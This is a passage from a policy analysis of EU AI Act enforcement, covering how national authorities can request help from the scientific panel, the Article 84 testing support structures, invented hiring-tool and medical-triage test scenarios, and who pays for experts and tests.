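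Under Article 81, the experts assist the AI Office, not the authority whose measure is in dispute. An authority that has banned a product therefore cannot use this route to get help defending the ban.

It is unclear whether Article 69 is a separate route. The European Commission's panel regulation gives the secretariat separate tasks for requests from market surveillance authorities and from member states, but its Article 14 covers only the first. Article 69 is also broader, because a member state could invoke it for a body that is not a market surveillance authority, such as an equality body.

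Other passages treat the two as the same. Recital 9 of the panel regulation describes market surveillance authorities calling on the panel, then requires the AI Office to give "Member States" a way to request "such support". A recital of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) describes Article 69 as a right to call upon "the panel's expertise".

If Article 69 applies on its own, a government could argue that it may borrow an expert without meeting the conditions in Article 14. The Commission is unlikely to accept this, because it would then have two sets of rules for sharing the same 60 people. Until the Commission clarifies this, a market surveillance authority would do best to cite both articles and meet the stricter conditions.

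### The procedure in Article 14

1. The AI Office provides "practical means" for authorities to send requests.
2. The authority states the purpose of the help, which must concern market surveillance under the AI Act. It also has to show that the help is necessary and proportionate.
3. The AI Office assesses the request, taking into account the panel's available capacity and the need to keep experts within reach of all member states.
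4. It processes the request within two weeks of receiving it in full. If it asks for more information, the request is incomplete until the authority replies.
5. If the AI Office accepts, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors, after consulting the panel's chair. If it refuses, it gives the authority its reasons.

The regulation does not define necessity or proportionality. Presumably, a request is necessary if the authority cannot reasonably answer the question with its own staff or other available help, and proportionate if the work requested suits the seriousness of the case.

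If the AI Office accepts the request, the Commission "shall" appoint three experts, whereas for other panel tasks it only "may" do so. The two-week limit applies to the AI Office's decision, and the regulation sets no deadline for appointing the experts or finishing the work. It also has no provision for a late decision, so a request that gets no reply is neither accepted nor refused.

The panel's capacity is part of the assessment, so a well-argued request can be refused because the panel is busy. The authority should be able to tell from the reasons for refusal whether to rewrite its request or try again later.

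### An invented request about a hiring tool

Suppose that in January 2028, a month after the duties for high-risk hiring systems begin, a recruitment firm in a small member state starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, so the national authority supervises the tool.

By February, the country's equality body has received 23 complaints from women who applied for jobs after parental leave. The authority collects the results of 4,000 applications and finds that the tool shortlisted 30% of the men and 21% of the women. The gap suggests discrimination but does not prove it, because the men and women may have applied for different jobs or had different experience. The authority has two people working on AI, a lawyer and a product inspector, and neither knows how to separate the effects of these differences from discrimination.

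The AI Office has not published any decisions on national requests, so the drafts below follow the wording of the regulation.

| Part of the request | Likely to succeed | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help decide an open case about one named tool | Find out whether hiring tools on the national market are fair |
| Questions | Does a woman's name or a career gap lower the rank of an otherwise identical CV? Are the firm's own bias tests sound? | Do these tools break the law, and how large should the fines be? |
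| Necessity | Staff compared the results and read the firm's documents but cannot isolate the cause; two local universities were unable to help | The authority has no AI specialists |
| Proportionality | About 20 expert days over eight weeks, with the authority's staff running the test | Three experts for six months, with a possible extension |
| Evidence | Complaints, shortlisting figures, technical documents and remote access to the tool | Newspaper articles about bias in AI |
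| Safeguards | Secure storage, and a list of the companies involved so that the secretariat can check for conflicts | None described |

With the weaker request, the experts would have to look for a case and then decide it. The AI Office also couldn't estimate how much of the panel's time the work would take.

Article 70 requires each member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. An authority that says only that it has no specialists in its statement on necessity is therefore admitting that its government may have broken this requirement. The AI Office would be wrong to refuse the request on that ground alone, because Recital 151, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 69 Access to the pool of experts by the Member States* (2024), gives strengthening national capacities as the reason for states' access to the experts. But the Office could reasonably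 decline to fill a permanent vacancy with temporary experts.

Suppose the authority sends the stronger request on 14 February. The AI Office asks on 21 February which languages the tool handles, and the authority answers on 24 February. The new deadline is 9 March. If the Commission appoints the team a week later, the experts will have about 11 weeks before the panel's first term ends. An eight-week job would leave about three weeks for delays, and the panel regulation does not specify what happens to unfinished work when a term ends.

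### What the experts could deliver

The experts would help most by designing a test that changes one thing at a time. For example, they could design 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. The authority would submit both CVs in each pair to the tool and record which ones it shortlisted.

Suppose the tool gives both versions the same result in 880 pairs, shortlists only the man in 90, and shortlists only the woman in 30. If the name made no difference, the 120 unequal results should split roughly 60–60, and a 90–30 split would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. The experts could then repeat the exercise, varying a one-year career gap instead of the name, since the complaints came from women returning from leave.

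The team could also review the firm's own bias tests and write an opinion on how far the results apply outside the experiment. A gap of six percentage points among invented CVs does not show that every employer using the tool has treated women unfairly, because employers may use different settings or ignore the ranking.

The authority has to obtain most of the evidence itself. Under Article 74, the firm must give it full access to the technical documentation and the training and testing data that it needs. The authority can get access to the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and if it has exhausted tests based on the firm's data and documents or found them insufficient. An expert opinion explaining why those tests left a question open could help to satisfy the second condition.

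If the cause seems to lie in the underlying model, the authority may need information that the recruitment firm does not have. Under Article 75(3), the authority can ask the AI Office for this information if it has made "all appropriate efforts" to get it and cannot finish its investigation without it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This request is separate from the request for experts, so an authority could get the experts' help and still be waiting for the information they need.

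### What the authority must decide itself

Panel members advise, and the Act gives them no power to order a company to do anything. They cannot enter the firm's offices or demand its files. In the example, the authority would still have to decide:

- whether the evidence shows that the tool breaks the AI Act;
- whether the firm must correct, withdraw or recall it, and by when;
- whether to impose a penalty under national law;
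- whether the problem extends beyond the country, in which case the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states.

Article 79 requires the authority to act "without undue delay" once it finds an infringement, and the firm then has at most 15 working days to comply. If the firm does not take adequate action, the authority must take provisional measures, such as restricting sales.

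The authority also has to cooperate with the equality body. Under Article 77, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical testing if documents are not enough to establish whether a high-risk system has infringed fundamental rights. The authority must then do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Such a request would strengthen the case for borrowing experts, because the authority would have a legal duty to test the tool and no staff able to do it. The equality body or a court would still have to determine whether an individual applicant suffered unlawful discrimination.

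### Limits on using the experts

Language may be a bigger problem than the law. The panel normally works in English, but a hiring tool in a small country may mostly process CVs in the national language. A career gap that looks ordinary in a translated CV may be worded unusually in the original. Many countries have only one national on the panel, and that person may know nothing about hiring. The authority would need local people to write or check the test CVs, and translators to translate the experts' opinion so its lawyers could use it in court.

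Panel experts cannot read some files, even though they have a duty of confidentiality. If a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation must stay on its premises. Only market surveillance authority staff with the right security clearance may read it. A panel member could still advise on how to test such a system, but could not read its technical documentation.

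Publishing the panel's opinion could also cause problems for an authority whose investigation is still open. The duty to publish applies to opinions written for national authorities, and none of its exceptions explicitly covers ongoing national investigations. However, Article 78 of the Act protects investigations, so the secretariat should be able to delay publication until the case is over. An authority would be wise to agree on the timing before the experts start writing.

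An expert may have a conflict of interest if the recruitment firm, the developer of the underlying model or a competitor funds their research. A less obvious conflict could arise if another member state objected to a ban on the hiring tool and the AI Office asked the panel to help assess the ban. The members who had advised the authority would then be judging a measure based on their own work. The Commission should choose different members for that task, although the regulation does not specifically require this.

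The panel regulation provides no appeal against a refusal. The authority can send a better request, since nothing limits the number of attempts, or its government can raise the matter in the AI Board. A member state might also be able to challenge the refusal in the EU's Court of Justice under general EU law, but the judgment would probably come long after the authority needed the experts.

### Has any authority used the procedure?

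There is no public sign that an authority had asked for help by early December 2026, or that the AI Office had opened a dedicated channel for requests. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions support for market surveillance but does not explain how to request it. The AI Office may have given authorities instructions privately. Even if it has not, an authority could write to the secretariat, which is already responsible for processing requests.

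The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke on 18 November to the AI Board, where national governments are represented. According to the European Commission, he and Laura Lázaro Cabrera, co-chair of the Advisory Forum, told members about their two bodies and explored "synergies" with the Board. In its account, the Commission does not mention any national request for the panel's help or any agreement on how to handle one.

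At the Board meeting, member states also shared their experience of appointing market surveillance authorities and dealing with banned AI practices. Authorities that are still being set up have few investigations, and the high-risk duties are not yet in force, which helps to explain the lack of visible requests.

The panel's own plans are less encouraging for national authorities. When the European Commission appointed the members in June, it included cross-border market surveillance among the subjects they would focus on. But market surveillance was not among the five areas of initial work the panel discussed on 23 November, and the Commission described the members' role that day only in terms of the rules for general-purpose AI. The panel may already be fully occupied with work for the AI Office by the time national requests arrive.

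### Fair rationing or dependence on the Commission?

The experts' time has to be rationed. If all 27 member states had one accepted request at once, they would need 81 places on teams, but the panel has 60 members with other jobs. Taking requests in order of arrival would favour countries with large authorities that can write them quickly. The AI Office can give priority to a country that has no other source of help, and it can notice when several authorities are asking about the same product.

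Some evidence also suggests that pooling specialists saves staff. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 more full-time staff to supervise the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus was to give it, while leaving the work with national authorities would have taken 117 across the member states. These figures concern supervision, not lending experts, and the Commission produced them to support its own proposal. Still, 27 authorities would plausibly duplicate one another's work if each hired its own specialist in testing hiring tools.

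The objection is that the AI Office allocates the experts' time but also needs it for its own work. Its evaluation unit is small, so it has good reason to use the panel heavily. The regulation reserves no share of the experts' time for national authorities, so the AI Office could assign most members to its own projects and then truthfully refuse a national request for lack of capacity.

To get help, an authority must also reveal its investigation to the Commission. This is usually harmless and may be useful, but the Commission could later have to rule on whether the resulting ban was justified. It would then have influenced both the authority's evidence and the outcome of the dispute. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, which is harder if they cannot investigate without the Commission's agreement.

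An authority whose request is refused can still pursue the case by hiring a consultant, approaching a university or seeking help from another country's authority. These alternatives are easiest for large, wealthy countries. The authority in the hiring example asked for panel members because its local universities could not help, so a refusal might end its investigation.

Central control seems justified, but the lack of outside scrutiny does not. The AI Office must report to the AI Board on the panel's requests for company documents but not on national authorities' requests for experts, so a government whose request is refused cannot tell whether others are having more success. Reporting the number of requests, refusals and expert days for each country would let the Board see whether access was fair without revealing the companies under investigation. The Board's next meeting, expected in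 early March 2027, would be a good time to agree on this, well before the first hiring cases.

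## How AI systems are to be tested for national authorities

In the hiring example, the panel's experts design the test and the authority's own staff run it. An authority without such staff needs a laboratory to run the test, and the testing support structures in Article 84 could fill that role. The Commission had not announced any of these structures by early December 2026, so the best guide to how one might work is the EU's experience with laboratories for radios, toys and other products.

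### Three tasks from product law

Article 84 takes most of its content from Article 21(6) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product surveillance. That paragraph gives three tasks to Union testing facilities, which are laboratories that test products for enforcers. The table quotes the tasks from the European Union (2024) text of the law, with an invented example of each.

| Task | Who may ask | Example for AI |
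|---|---|---|
| "carry out testing of products" | A market surveillance authority, the Commission or the Union Product Compliance Network | Run a credit-scoring system on 5,000 invented loan applications and count its errors |
| "provide independent technical or scientific advice" | The Network and, under Article 84, the AI Board, the Commission or a market surveillance authority | Judge whether a company's own accuracy tests are sound |
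| "develop new techniques and methods of analysis" | The law names nobody | Write software that checks whether an image generator marks its output as AI-generated |

The Union Product Compliance Network brings together national enforcers and the Commission to coordinate product surveillance. It can request a test under this list, while the AI Board can request only advice.

The third task may be the most useful at first, because the technical standards for high-risk AI are late and laboratories have few agreed methods. If a structure developed a sound way to test hiring tools, all 27 member states could use it, including those with enough staff to run the tests themselves.

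Article 84 adopts the list of tasks in Article 21 but not the other paragraphs, which require a Union testing facility to be a public laboratory, to be accredited and to work "solely" for enforcers and other government bodies. Read literally, Article 84 would let the Commission designate a private company that also sells its services to AI developers. This reading is more convincing than the view that the safeguards come with the tasks, because the Act cites only one paragraph of Article 21 and gives the AI structures a different name. The Commission could still include the same safeguards in its conditions for designation.

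### No designation by December 2026

Searches of the web and the news on 6 December 2026 found no designated structure for AI testing support, so there is no remit to describe. The Commission's known calls for product laboratories do not cover AI.

The European Commission's copy of Article 84 sets no deadline or procedure for choosing a testing support structure. The duty to designate one has applied since 2 August 2026, but a four-month delay is not clearly a breach. The date of 2 December 2027 is more important because the Annex III duties begin then and authorities will have many more systems to examine.

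The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 84, since the amendments in the EU text go from Article 77 to Article 95. The Omnibus may still affect how long national authorities wait for a test, because the AI Office now supervises more systems and can send them to the same laboratory.

Product law may bring a larger change. The Product Compliance Institute's *Revision of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* (2025) reports that the EU opened a public consultation on revising that regulation. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission was expected to propose a "European Product Act" in the third quarter of 2026, and the act would absorb the surveillance rules. If it replaces Article 21 of the regulation, legislators will have to update the reference in Article 84 of the AI Act. They could also settle who may run an AI testing structure and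 whether it may work for companies.

### How the EU chooses laboratories for other products

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1267* (2022) provides two routes to becoming a Union testing facility. Public laboratories in the member states apply through an open call, while the European Commission can designate one of its own laboratories directly. In both cases, the Commission first consults the Network on which products need a laboratory and on the conditions for designation. It must review each designation regularly and can withdraw it if the laboratory no longer meets the conditions.

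This system took a long time to set up. The EU adopted the underlying law in June 2019, but Agence Europe's *Market surveillance; European Commission has launched consultation period* (2022) reported that the Commission did not consult on the procedure until March 2022. The first call opened on 26 July 2022, with a deadline two months later, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for expression of interest* (2022). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/733* (2023) designated laboratories in Lithuania and France on 3 April 2023.

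The first designations therefore came almost four years after the law and just over eight months after the call. If a call for AI took as long to lead to a designation, the Commission would have to open it by late March 2027 to have a structure in place before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

At least three more designations have followed.

| Date of decision | Laboratory | Products |
|---|---|---|
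| 3 April 2023 | Communications Regulatory Authority, Lithuania | Radio equipment |
| 3 April 2023 | Service Commun des Laboratoires, France | Toys |
| 27 May 2024 | HBLFA Francisco Josephinum, Austria | Ecodesign and energy labelling |
| 21 March 2025 | Communications Regulatory Authority, Lithuania | Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another) |
| 2 July 2026 | General Chemical State Laboratory, Greece | Textiles |

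An open call does not guarantee a suitable laboratory. The call that led the European Commission (2024) to designate the Austrian laboratory also covered construction products, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. Construction products appeared again in the call behind *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/526* (European Commission, 2025), which suggests the earlier call had not filled the category. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1481* (European Commission, 2026) designates a laboratory only for textiles, although its call also covered machinery. If long-established industries attract so few candidates, the first call for AI could easily fail.

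The European Commission's most recent call, *Personal protective equipment (PPE) and Pyrotechnic Articles and Explosives for Civil Uses*, closed on 16 October 2026 and offered at most two designations.

### What the Lithuanian laboratory does

The Lithuanian regulator has published the most detail about its work. In 2023 it tested 54 types of radio equipment and 50 types of electrical apparatus, according to the Communications Regulatory Authority's *21 types of equipment and apparatus are withdrawn from the market* (2024). In each group, 44% of the types broke the technical rules. The regulator also tested 35 types of electrical apparatus for regulators or companies in other countries, and was preparing to test radios for a campaign in 12 EU countries.

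A laboratory does not get everything it needs as soon as it is designated. The Communications Regulatory Authority opened a new laboratory in Kaunas in December 2024, 20 months after its first designation. A year later, it announced in *Electronic devices posing health risks will now face faster withdrawal* (2025) that it was starting to test the radiation from mobile phones. Instead of a radio chamber, an AI structure would need secure computers, test data and specialists whom many companies also want to hire.

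Accreditation, the official confirmation that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, could be harder for AI than for radios. The Communications Regulatory Authority's *Scope of Accreditation* (2025) lists the objects that the Lithuanian laboratory may test, what it measures and the standard that contains each method. An AI laboratory could easily list "hiring software" as an object and "differences between men and women" as what it measures, but it would struggle to name a standard until standards bodies had agreed on methods. The Commission could designate a structure for advice and research first, then add accredited tests as standards appear.

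### Who could test AI systems?

The Joint Research Centre would probably be the quickest choice, because the Commission could appoint it without a call if the Commission followed the product rules. It also has relevant experience, since its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency studies the algorithms of large online platforms to help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act. But the Joint Research Centre belongs to the Commission, so a company fighting a national ban could object that the Commission was judging its own evidence.

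National public laboratories are more independent of the Commission and closer to the authorities that need help. They know the local language, and some are already accredited to test medical devices or machines. But a laboratory that can check whether a heart monitor measures correctly may have nobody who can test the AI that interprets the readings. The Commission could designate several laboratories for different fields, since Article 84 allows "one or more" structures.

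The EU-funded testing and experimentation facilities come closest to having the right equipment. These are networks of laboratories and test sites for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. Companies use them to test products in realistic conditions, and the health network includes hospitals. But their customers are the companies an enforcer may need to investigate.

Suppose a facility helps a firm improve its medical software, and an authority later asks the same facility whether the software is safe. A bad result could put off future customers and would suggest that the facility had given poor advice. The staff may also remember weaknesses that the firm told them about in confidence. If companies expected the facility to use such knowledge against them, they would hide their problems from it, and it could no longer help them make safer products.

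Product law avoids this conflict by limiting Union testing facilities to government work. The limit may be harder to apply than it looks, because the Lithuanian laboratory's 35 foreign tests in 2023 included some requested by companies ("economic operators"). This was not necessarily a breach, because the tests were of electrical apparatus and the laboratory was then designated only for radio equipment.

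Dividing the work may be the most sensible arrangement. The Joint Research Centre could develop methods, and national laboratories could run the tests. The testing and experimentation facilities could lend equipment and test sites, but only for products they had not helped to develop.

### Sandboxes and other tests for companies

The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops or tries out a new system under an authority's supervision, usually before selling it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" as well as a product safety law. Sandboxes fit that description well, but testing support structures exist to help enforcers.

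| Type of testing | Who starts it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing support structure | An enforcer | Find out how a system behaves, usually once it is on sale |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company | Develop a system with guidance from an authority |
| Real-world testing | A company | Try a system outside the laboratory before selling it |
| Third-party conformity assessment | A company | Get an independent body to check the system before sale |
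| Testing and experimentation facility | A company | Improve a product |

The Digital Omnibus now allows the AI Office to run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies, and allows companies to test more kinds of high-risk product in real-world conditions. When a system supervised by the AI Office needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission must use notified bodies, the independent organisations that normally assess products. A testing support structure will therefore not have to carry out these assessments.

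A company cannot use a good result from a sandbox to refuse a later test. The system may have changed since then, or hospitals and employers may use it in ways that nobody tried in the sandbox.

### An invented test of a medical triage system

Suppose that by October 2028 the Commission has designated a laboratory. A company has recently begun selling software that helps emergency departments decide which patients need a doctor first. The software reads a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and the nurse's notes, then labels the case urgent or non-urgent. According to its instructions, it misses no more than 5% of urgent cases. Three hospitals report that it labelled older women with heart attacks as non-urgent.

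The national authority for medical devices asks the laboratory for a test. It names the product and version, attaches the hospitals' reports and asks how often the software misses urgent cases among men and women, below and above the age of 65. Article 84 sets no time limit for the work, so the authority and the laboratory agree on ten weeks.

The authority orders the company to supply the technical documentation and a copy of the current version. The laboratory tests the copy on its own computers, where the company cannot alter it during the test. The laboratory also runs 200 cases through a hospital's ordinary account to check that the copy behaves like the product on sale. If the authority suspected that the company would supply a special version, it could buy a licence "under a cover identity", a power that Regulation 2019/1020 gives to market surveillance authorities.

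Six hospitals provide past cases with the patients' names removed, after checking that data protection law allows this. None of the six supplied data for training the software, which might do unusually well on cases it had already seen. Two doctors use what happened to the patient afterwards to judge whether each case was urgent, without seeing the software's answer. A third doctor settles any disagreement.

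### Choosing the sample and reading the results

The laboratory wants to measure the miss rate in each group to within about two percentage points. It starts from the company's figure of 5% and uses a standard formula, in which 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

The laboratory rounds this up to 500 urgent cases in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in total. If one patient in ten is urgent, a random sample of 2,000 patients would contain only about 200 urgent cases, or roughly 50 per group, so the laboratory selects urgent cases deliberately. It also adds 500 non-urgent cases per group to count false alarms.

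Before the first run, the laboratory writes down the groups it will compare, the definition of a missed case and the calculations it will make. Otherwise it could try many comparisons and report only the most striking one.

| Patients | Urgent cases missed, out of 500 | Miss rate | Likely range | False alarms, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 20 | 4% | 2.3–5.7% | 50 |
| Women under 65 | 25 | 5% | 3.1–6.9% | 55 |
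| Men aged 65 and over | 30 | 6% | 3.9–8.1% | 60 |
| Women aged 65 and over | 60 | 12% | 9.2–14.8% | 45 |

The software clearly misses more than 5% of urgent cases among older women. The miss rate for older men is also above 5%, but the excess could be due to chance. Across all four groups the miss rate is 6.75%, so a test that ignored age and sex would have shown a small overall problem but not the serious one among older women.

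Older women have the fewest false alarms, which suggests that the software tends to underestimate how ill they are. If their cases were just harder to assess, it would probably produce more false alarms as well as more missed cases.

The software uses a language model to read the nurse's notes, so it may label the same case differently on different runs. The laboratory therefore runs every case five times, but includes only the first run in the table because a hospital would normally run the software once per patient. In 280 of the 4,000 cases, or 7%, the label changes at least once. The repeats measure how consistent the software is, but they do not increase the number of patients in the sample.

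### The report and the authority's decision

The laboratory reports which version of the software it tested, its method, the results and their limits. For example, it might report that a test on old records from six hospitals cannot show how often a nurse would notice a wrong label and overrule it. The laboratory should leave it to the authority to decide whether the software breaks the law.

That question is harder to answer than it would be for a mobile phone. The Lithuanian regulator can compare a phone's radiation with a fixed limit of 2 watts per kilogram for the head and trunk. The AI Act sets no maximum error rate for triage, but it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes the provider state that level in the instructions. The company's own figure of 5% therefore gives the authority a useful standard. A company that stated a higher error rate would be harder to fault, and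 the authority would need medical experts to say what rate is acceptable.

Under Regulation 2019/1020, the authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it takes a measure. It can act first if health or safety requires urgent action. Here it immediately warns hospitals not to rely on the software for women aged 65 and over, and hears the company afterwards. The regulation allows such warnings and conditions when a product is dangerous only in certain circumstances. If the risk is serious and no milder measure would work, the authority must withdraw or recall the product, or ban its sale.

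The decision has to state its exact grounds. A lawyer and a judge must therefore be able to follow the laboratory's report, and another laboratory should be able to repeat the test.

### When the software changes after the test

Five weeks later the company releases a corrected version. The laboratory collects 500 new urgent cases and 500 new non-urgent ones from women aged 65 and over. It does not reuse the old cases because the company has seen some of them in the report and could have adjusted the software to pass.

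The new version misses 28 of the urgent cases, or 5.6%, which is consistent with the company's figure. But false alarms have doubled from 45 to 90. More patients who could safely wait now go to the front of the queue, which may delay treatment for others. The laboratory also has to retest the other three groups, since a change that helps older women could make the results worse for another group. The authority can then decide whether to lift its warning.

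A company does not have to repeat its own conformity assessment after every update. Novelli and colleagues argued that only a clear and relevant change in a system's risks should count as a significant modification, and that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) usually would not. They also suggested that regulators approve plans for expected changes in advance, as they do for some medical products. An update could therefore be too small to require a new assessment but still change the error rate for one group of people, so an enforcement laboratory may need to retest a system more often than the company has to reassess it.

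Toys are much simpler to test than AI systems. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) describes a campaign in which authorities from 13 countries supplied 88 toys for testing. Of these, 53 failed to meet the standards for interference, and authorities had banned sales of 22 products by June 2026. A simple toy car that causes interference in Portugal will also do so in Latvia, and the cars sold next month will normally be the same as the one tested.

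The triage software might work well in one hospital and badly in another where patients are older or nurses write their notes in a different language. Its test result applies to the version and settings tested, and to patients similar to those in the sample. Another country could rely on the result only after checking that these conditions were close enough to its own.

One advantage of testing software is that a laboratory can run thousands of cases without wearing out the product or buying another. Most of the work is collecting the cases and getting doctors to label them. The laboratory can then test a competing product on the same cases, or translate the notes for an authority elsewhere. It would have to keep the cases secret, because a company that obtained them could train its software to pass.

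## Who pays for the experts, the staff and the tests

The laboratory in the triage example needs doctors, computers and ten weeks of staff time, but Article 84 does not specify who pays for them. The rules on panel members' pay are clearer, at least for work that the AI Office requests.

### What panel members earn

Under Article 9 of the European Commission's panel regulation, only rapporteurs and contributors are paid, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members receive no fee for attending meetings or for alerts they start themselves, so those who travelled to the meeting on 23 November probably gave up at least a day without pay.

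The rule on travel is broader. The Commission reimburses travel for any of the panel's activities, so members who met to draft an alert could claim their train fares. It also covers subsistence costs if the secretariat considers them appropriate. This money has to come from the Commission departments' annual budgets, so if it ran out in October, members might have to meet online for the rest of the year.

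Neither the regulation nor the European Commission's 2025 call for experts gives a daily rate. Both refer to the "provisions in force at the Commission". The best available guide is the Commission's *Contracts* page for outside experts who assess grant applications and monitor EU projects, which gives a rate of €450 a day, or €225 for half a day. The page does not mention the panel, so applying this rate to its members is an inference. The Commission could also agree on different terms for work from home, as it does for remote grant assessors.

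The panel regulation does not limit the number of paid days. Under the Commission's usual terms, each contract sets a maximum fee, and experts receive less if they do less work.

The hypothetical request about a hiring tool involved about 20 expert days. The table adds one two-day visit to the authority by all three experts, based on the Commission's usual allowances and an assumed travel cost of €300 per expert.

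| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 20 days × €450 | €9,000 |
| Hotel | 3 people × 1 night × €168 | €504 |
| Daily allowance | 3 people × 2 days × €113 | €678 |
| Travel | 3 people × €300 | €900 |
| Total | | €11,082 |

This leaves out the authority's own staff, who have to run the test, and the translators.

At €450 a day, someone who worked 220 days a year would earn €99,000 before tax. That is a reasonable income for many academics, but an AI company could easily offer more. The rate suits people who already have a salary and an employer willing to release them. A self-employed specialist would have to turn down other work and might struggle to afford to serve on the panel.

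The fees are a small expense for the Commission. If all 60 members worked 20 paid days in a year, they would cost €540,000. Members will probably run out of free time before the Commission runs out of money for their fees.

### The fee for member states

The original Article 69 allowed the EU to charge member states for the experts' help and left the fee levels and recoverable costs to the Commission's implementing act on the panel. The Commission adopted that act in March 2025 without a fee schedule. The law still allowed fees when the panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, but the Commission had not set any.

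The Digital Omnibus closed this gap the following month by replacing paragraph 2 of the article. Under the new paragraph, member states "may be required to pay fees for the advice and support" they receive from the experts. The rate is equivalent to what the Commission pays under the panel regulation, the implementing act referred to in Article 68(1), which in turn refers to the Commission's general rules. If the Commission pays panel members €450 a day, a member state would pay the same rate.

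Recital 30 of the Omnibus describes the change as simplifying the fee structure. The change removes the need for a separate price list and prevents the Commission from charging governments more than it pays for similar work.

### Who pays for a national request?

The amendment sets the fee but leaves open who pays it. The words "may be required" imply that some other rule or decision will make payment compulsory, but the panel regulation contains no such rule. Article 9 does not clearly oblige the Commission to pay either, because it covers only tasks requested by the AI Office, and a market surveillance authority requests support itself. Read strictly, the regulation gives an expert who spends seven days on the hiring tool no right to a fee from anyone.

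The Commission could solve this by treating every national request it accepts as a task from the AI Office. It already appoints the same kind of team for both. But recital 30 refers to fees that member states may have to pay "to the experts", which suggests that a government would pay the experts directly for help with its own case.

The rule on who pays for travel is a little clearer. The amended paragraph no longer mentions recoverable costs, and the Commission reimburses travel for the panel's activities, which include helping national authorities. In the hiring example, the Commission would therefore probably pay the €2,082 for travel, hotels and allowances, leaving €9,000 in dispute.

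There is a fair argument for charging governments. The Act requires each country to employ enough AI specialists of its own, and countries that do so might object to subsidising those that do not. A fee would also discourage authorities from asking for help they do not need, though this reason is weaker because the AI Office already has to refuse unnecessary requests.

The argument against is that the same fee burdens some countries more than others. Where public salaries are low, €9,000 could pay a local specialist for several months. The original paragraph required the Commission to consider effective access for all member states when it set the fees. The new paragraph drops this requirement, although the AI Office must still consider access when it decides on a request.

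### What this means for a small authority

For most authorities, €9,000 would be a modest price for three leading specialists. An authority might still struggle to find the money in the middle of a budget year, especially if it did not know whether it would have to pay. Before sending a request, it would be wise to ask the AI Office for a written answer on whether it must pay and an estimate of the number of days.

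The size of the team also affects the cost. A day when all three experts work would cost €1,350, even if the authority needs only one of them. An authority with a narrow question could ask that the rapporteur do most of the work and the contributors only check the result.

The authority may be able to recover the money, including the experts' fees, from the recruitment firm if the hiring tool infringed the Act. EU product law allows member states to let their authorities reclaim enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. The Omnibus gives the AI Office a similar right to reclaim the cost of staff and technical resources for the AI systems it supervises.

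If the tool turned out to be lawful, the authority would bear the cost itself. This gives a poorly funded authority a financial reason to find an infringement, which a company could use to question the authority's impartiality. Governments can reduce the problem by budgeting for expert help on the assumption that they won't recover the money.

### The permanent staff

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre have to organise all this work through the panel's secretariat. Neither the panel regulation nor the European Commission's page on the panel gives the secretariat's staff numbers or explains how the two departments divide the work.

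Handling requests might not take many people. If each national request took five working days of checking, contracts and payments, 27 requests would take 135 days, or about 60% of one employee's year. Technical staff are harder to replace, because someone in the AI Office has to understand the panel's advice and turn it into tests or questions for a company.

The AI Office's evaluation unit, which does much of this work for general-purpose models, grew from 36 people in late July 2026 to about 40 in September.

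The Commission estimated that it would need 53 more full-time staff under the Omnibus to supervise AI systems. That is different work, so the estimate does not mean that the Commission has filled 40 of 53 posts. The Commission also made the estimate before legislators settled which systems the AI Office would supervise, and the final law sets no number of posts against which to measure recruitment.

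### Contracts with outside evaluators

The Commission also buys technical help from organisations. In July 2025 the AI Office opened a tender for work on the risks of general-purpose models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* gives the tender's value as €9,080,000. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's funding programme for digital technology, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

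The tender has six parts, or lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents. The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the work that the five risk lots share:

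- workshops with the AI Office to describe how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes too high;
- new evaluation tools that only the Commission may use;
- adapting existing public tests to the same purpose;
- a standard procedure and report template for assessing risks;
- complex tests on demand, such as red teaming or "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task;
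- regular briefings on new models, incidents and safeguards.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the first lot. It will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop the biological tests. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working with partners on the sociotechnical lot, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

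| | Panel members | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Individuals, in a personal capacity | Organisations and their staff |
| How the Commission chooses them | Call for experts | Public tender |
| Typical work | Opinions, advice and alerts | Tests, software and regular briefings |
| Who can use the results | Normally the public, since opinions are published | The Commission, for the new evaluation tools |
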